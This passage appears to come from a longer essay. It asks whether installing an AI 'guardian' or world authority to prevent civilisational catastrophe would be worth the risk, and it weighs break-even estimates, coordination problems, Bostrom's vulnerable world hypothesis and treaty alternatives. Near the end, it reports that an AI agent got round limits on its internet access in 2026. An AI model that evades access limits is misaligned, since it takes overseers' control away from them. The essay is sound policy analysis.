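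These figures are too favourable to the guardian, because they leave out any risk that remains once it is installed. If an annual risk of 0.05 per cent remains, perhaps because someone might still capture the guardian, the break-even time for states with an annual risk of 0.1 per cent doubles to about 210 years. If the risk is as high with the guardian as without it, the guardian never breaks even. The figures also leave out the possibility that states become safer. If their annual risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every 50 years, the total risk for all time is 7 per cent, and a guardian with a 10 per cent chance of failure is never worth installing. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls at the same rate, the guardian still breaks even after about 11 years.

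The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that any effort to prevent extinction is worth far more if the world will be much safer afterwards. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises that average to five. If the risk is 20 per cent this century but 1 per cent in each later century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 80 centuries to 100.

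A guardian that collapsed after a century would therefore achieve little. In Thorstad's first example, with a 10 per cent chance of failure at the start, it would raise humanity's average survival time from 4 centuries to 4.5. The break-even times in the table are the minimum number of years the guardian must keep the world safe. With an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of failure, it would have to last 105 years, longer than the United Nations has existed. Its supporters might reply that an AI could last much longer than any human institution. But it would do so only if it were very hard to remove, and a mistake in its design would then last just as long.

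Waiting is another option. Suppose that 20 more years of research would cut the chance of a failed installation from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If the annual risk of catastrophe without a guardian is 0.1 per cent, the risk over those 20 years is about 2 per cent. That is less than the 5-point reduction in the chance of a failed installation, so it is better to wait. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the risk over 20 years is about 18 per cent, and it is better to go ahead. People who want a guardian eventually should therefore want one now only if they think the present risk is high.

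The 10 per cent is an assumption, and there is no record from which to estimate it. Laplace's rule gives 1/(0 + 2), or 50 per cent, for a guardian that nobody has ever installed. That is not a serious forecast, but the same rule gives the 1.2 per cent annual risk of nuclear use.

The risk of leaving states in charge also has to be guessed. If one nuclear use in ten led to devastation, and civilisation never recovered from one devastation in ten, Laplace's 1.2 per cent yearly chance of nuclear use would mean a 0.012 per cent yearly chance of permanent collapse. A guardian with a 10 per cent chance of failure would then take nearly 900 years to break even. If engineered diseases or other new weapons raised the yearly risk to 1 per cent, it would take about ten years. The record since 1945 doesn't show which estimate is right, because it covers only the dangers that existed in those years.

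## Whether a poor record would show that a guardian is needed

Even if states cannot coordinate well enough to prevent a civilisational catastrophe, it doesn't follow that humanity should create a guardian. The case for a guardian also assumes that it would work and that creating one would be less risky than going without. A poor record supports neither assumption. The governments with that record would also have to build the guardian, or let somebody else build it.

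### The makers' problem

States that can't agree to let inspectors into each other's germ laboratories are unlikely to agree on an authority that could overrule all of them. If they could agree on such an authority, they could probably agree on inspections too, and would have less need of a guardian.

This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because countries that would break an ordinary treaty could still vote for an enforcer. In the ten-country game, every country gains 3 by refusing to cut its pollution. Suppose the countries vote instead on a guardian that would fine any country more than 3 for not cutting, and that takes power only if all ten accept. When the other nine have accepted, a country that refuses gets 0, because there is no guardian and nobody cuts, while a country that accepts gets 6.

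The vote works only if the guardian needs every country's consent and no country can leave afterwards. Countries must also trust the guardian. Suppose each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will capture the guardian. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, minus a tenth of the loss from capture, so a country refuses if it would lose more than 54 from capture. That is nine times its gain from cooperation, but a nuclear power could easily put the loss from being at a rival's mercy higher. Governments that trusted each other enough to accept this risk would find it easy to agree to ordinary inspections, so the distrust that makes cooperation hard also makes it hard to agree on a guardian.

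Goertzel sees two ways around this problem. One party could install his AI Nanny without asking anyone else, or governments could cooperate once the danger became obvious.

Unilateral installation removes the need for agreement, but whoever installed a guardian first would be choosing it for everyone. It also fits poorly with Goertzel's own design, because if a strong majority of people opposed the installation, the makers would be doing the kind of thing they had designed the Nanny to avoid.

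Rivals might also try to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a similar plan that the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024. The United States would race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), spend part of its lead on safety, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and his co-authors object that the plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States. They doubt that either country would start a preventive war now, since both have nuclear weapons and leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would be greater if one side's AI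 were visibly improving extremely fast.

Goertzel's other reply, the hope that leaders will cooperate once they see a danger clearly, concedes more. If they will, the incapacity premise is false for visible dangers, and the case for a guardian depends on dangers that nobody sees in time. Governments frightened by a different danger might still build a guardian as a precaution against those. But the hope is doubtful, since, as Bostrom points out, a technology more dangerous than nuclear weapons might strengthen the will to cooperate and also give states stronger reasons to cheat.

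### A record compared with a design

Supporters of a guardian compare what states have done with what the guardian's designers intend it to do. The economist Harold Demsetz objected to this kind of comparison in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued that markets invest less in invention than would be ideal, and that government should therefore pay for more of it. Demsetz called this reasoning the "nirvana approach" and argued that a real institution can fall short of an ideal even if no other real institution would do better.

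The argument for a world government risks two of the mistakes he described, which are assuming that the alternative lacks the fault found in the present arrangement and assuming that people would behave better under it. Oil companies, generals and anxious voters influence national governments, and they would try to influence a world government too. National governments already have the authority to end their own fossil fuel subsidies, yet many still pay them. Bostrom writes that "with effective global governance" the solution to a safe first strike becomes "trivial", because the authority could prohibit it. In calling the governance "effective", he assumes that the authority would use its power well.

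An AI guardian might be immune to lobbying, but its makers would have to get its goals right. Goertzel admits that specifying them precisely is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He would tell the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He argues that a Nanny should be judged by whether it would be better than the alternatives, not by whether it would be absolutely safe. Demsetz asked for the same kind of comparison, but it is hard to make here because there are eight decades of evidence about the existing international system and none about an AI guardian.

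Supporters can fairly answer that anything new lacks a record, and that a history of near disasters can justify an untried remedy. In July 1885 Louis Pasteur gave his rabies vaccine to Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old boy whom a rabid dog had bitten many times. Pasteur had tested the vaccine on dogs but had almost no evidence about people. Doctors expected the boy to die without treatment, so trying the vaccine made sense, and he survived.

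The boy's case was much clearer than civilisation's. Nobody knows that catastrophe is close to certain without a guardian, and if the annual risk is low, a guardian might need centuries to make up for the risk of installing it. Pasteur could also test his treatment on animals first, and a failure would have killed only one patient. Trying out a limited guardian, perhaps one with authority over a single technology, would provide useful evidence, but it might not predict how the same system would behave once nobody could switch it off.

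### Objections to the vulnerable world argument

Poor coordination leads to devastation only if some technology makes devastation possible, and the record of treaties can't show whether one will. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving toward such a technology. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had looked at an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons score about the same per dollar, and heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

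This is a good answer to people who claim the trend is already visible, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who worries about a single invention that breaks it. A chart of explosives up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. The physicist Michael Nielsen recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's military chief of staff, said the atomic bomb would "never go off" and claimed to speak as an expert in explosives.

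Hanson also objects to planning around unlikely, extreme scenarios. He thinks it may produce bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". There are also extreme scenarios in which stronger government causes the disaster, and it is hard to weigh the two kinds against each other. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them well known already. Hanson replies that someone looking for new advantages should also look for new drawbacks.

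Nielsen points out that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make destruction nearly inevitable, even if the world remains as loosely governed as it is now. He sees a range of positions between the two. He takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously and thinks recent science should make people doubt the friendly one. He disagrees mainly about the remedy, because he suspects there are solutions other than worldwide policing.

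Technology might be one alternative to a guardian. Fast, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could limit the harm from an engineered disease without anyone watching every laboratory. A guardian that held back risky research could easily delay these defences too. Faster research would bring both the defences and the dangers sooner, and nobody can reliably predict which would arrive first. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones, which requires somebody to tell them apart early enough.

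### Remedies short of a guardian

Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, track key materials and strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. He warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. But governments can begin most of them without waiting for a treaty, and drop the ones that don't work.

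Stronger verification would help with weapons that states keep secret. Bostrom suggests that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it "equally plausible" that stronger surveillance and policing at home would make conflict between states worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance equipment might also replace the neutral inspector whom Coe and Vaynman describe, if both sides trusted its builders.

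Surveillance strong enough to prevent catastrophes could also serve a tyrant. Nielsen proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would catch catastrophic threats and preserve ordinary liberties. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use. If five bodies must all agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request, all five would approve only one such request in 100,000. But if each has a 95 per cent chance of approving a genuine emergency request, all five would approve only 77 per cent of the time. The protection against abuse is also much weaker if one party can put pressure on all five at once.

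Treaties can also cover a single technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous.

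| Training computation (basic arithmetic operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the upper limit. The coalition would track the specialised chips used to train AI, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even a pact between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless they enforced it on everyone else.

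The main weakness is that limits on computation go out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a training run at the legal limit in four years would match one 81 times as large today. The plan therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to check than chips. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The agreement would be far narrower than a guardian, though the coalition could still use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt other countries' projects.

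Deudney's plan for mutual nuclear restraint goes further, though Craig thinks such an order would amount to American rule. The plan is also as untried as a guardian, so Demsetz's warning applies to it too. But states could introduce it in stages and withdraw if it failed, which makes an irreversible mistake less likely.

### Coordination over AI in 2026

Governments and companies now face this kind of problem with AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for coordination on the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that summer. In September it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Companies can evidently hold back, but OpenAI did so alone and after its own systems had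 misbehaved. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce.

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to "exchange views" but set no limit on what either country may build. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Americans hoped to advance the dialogue at the Shenzhen summit, UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported. Washington and Moscow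 set up their hotline in 1963 and signed SALT I nine years later, so a channel for warnings can come years before any limits.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make humans more likely to lose control of AI. Competitors would have less time to make their systems safe, keep more of their work secret, and find it harder to cooperate on safety research. They think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. If so, the two countries may have an easier problem than the ten-country game suggests. Each also benefits if the other keeps control of its systems, so both have a reason to share safety methods, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This could be too optimistic if either country is working in secret. But if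 Rendall and colleagues are right about races, a contest to install the first AI guardian would be especially dangerous, because the country that spent the least time checking its guardian might well win.
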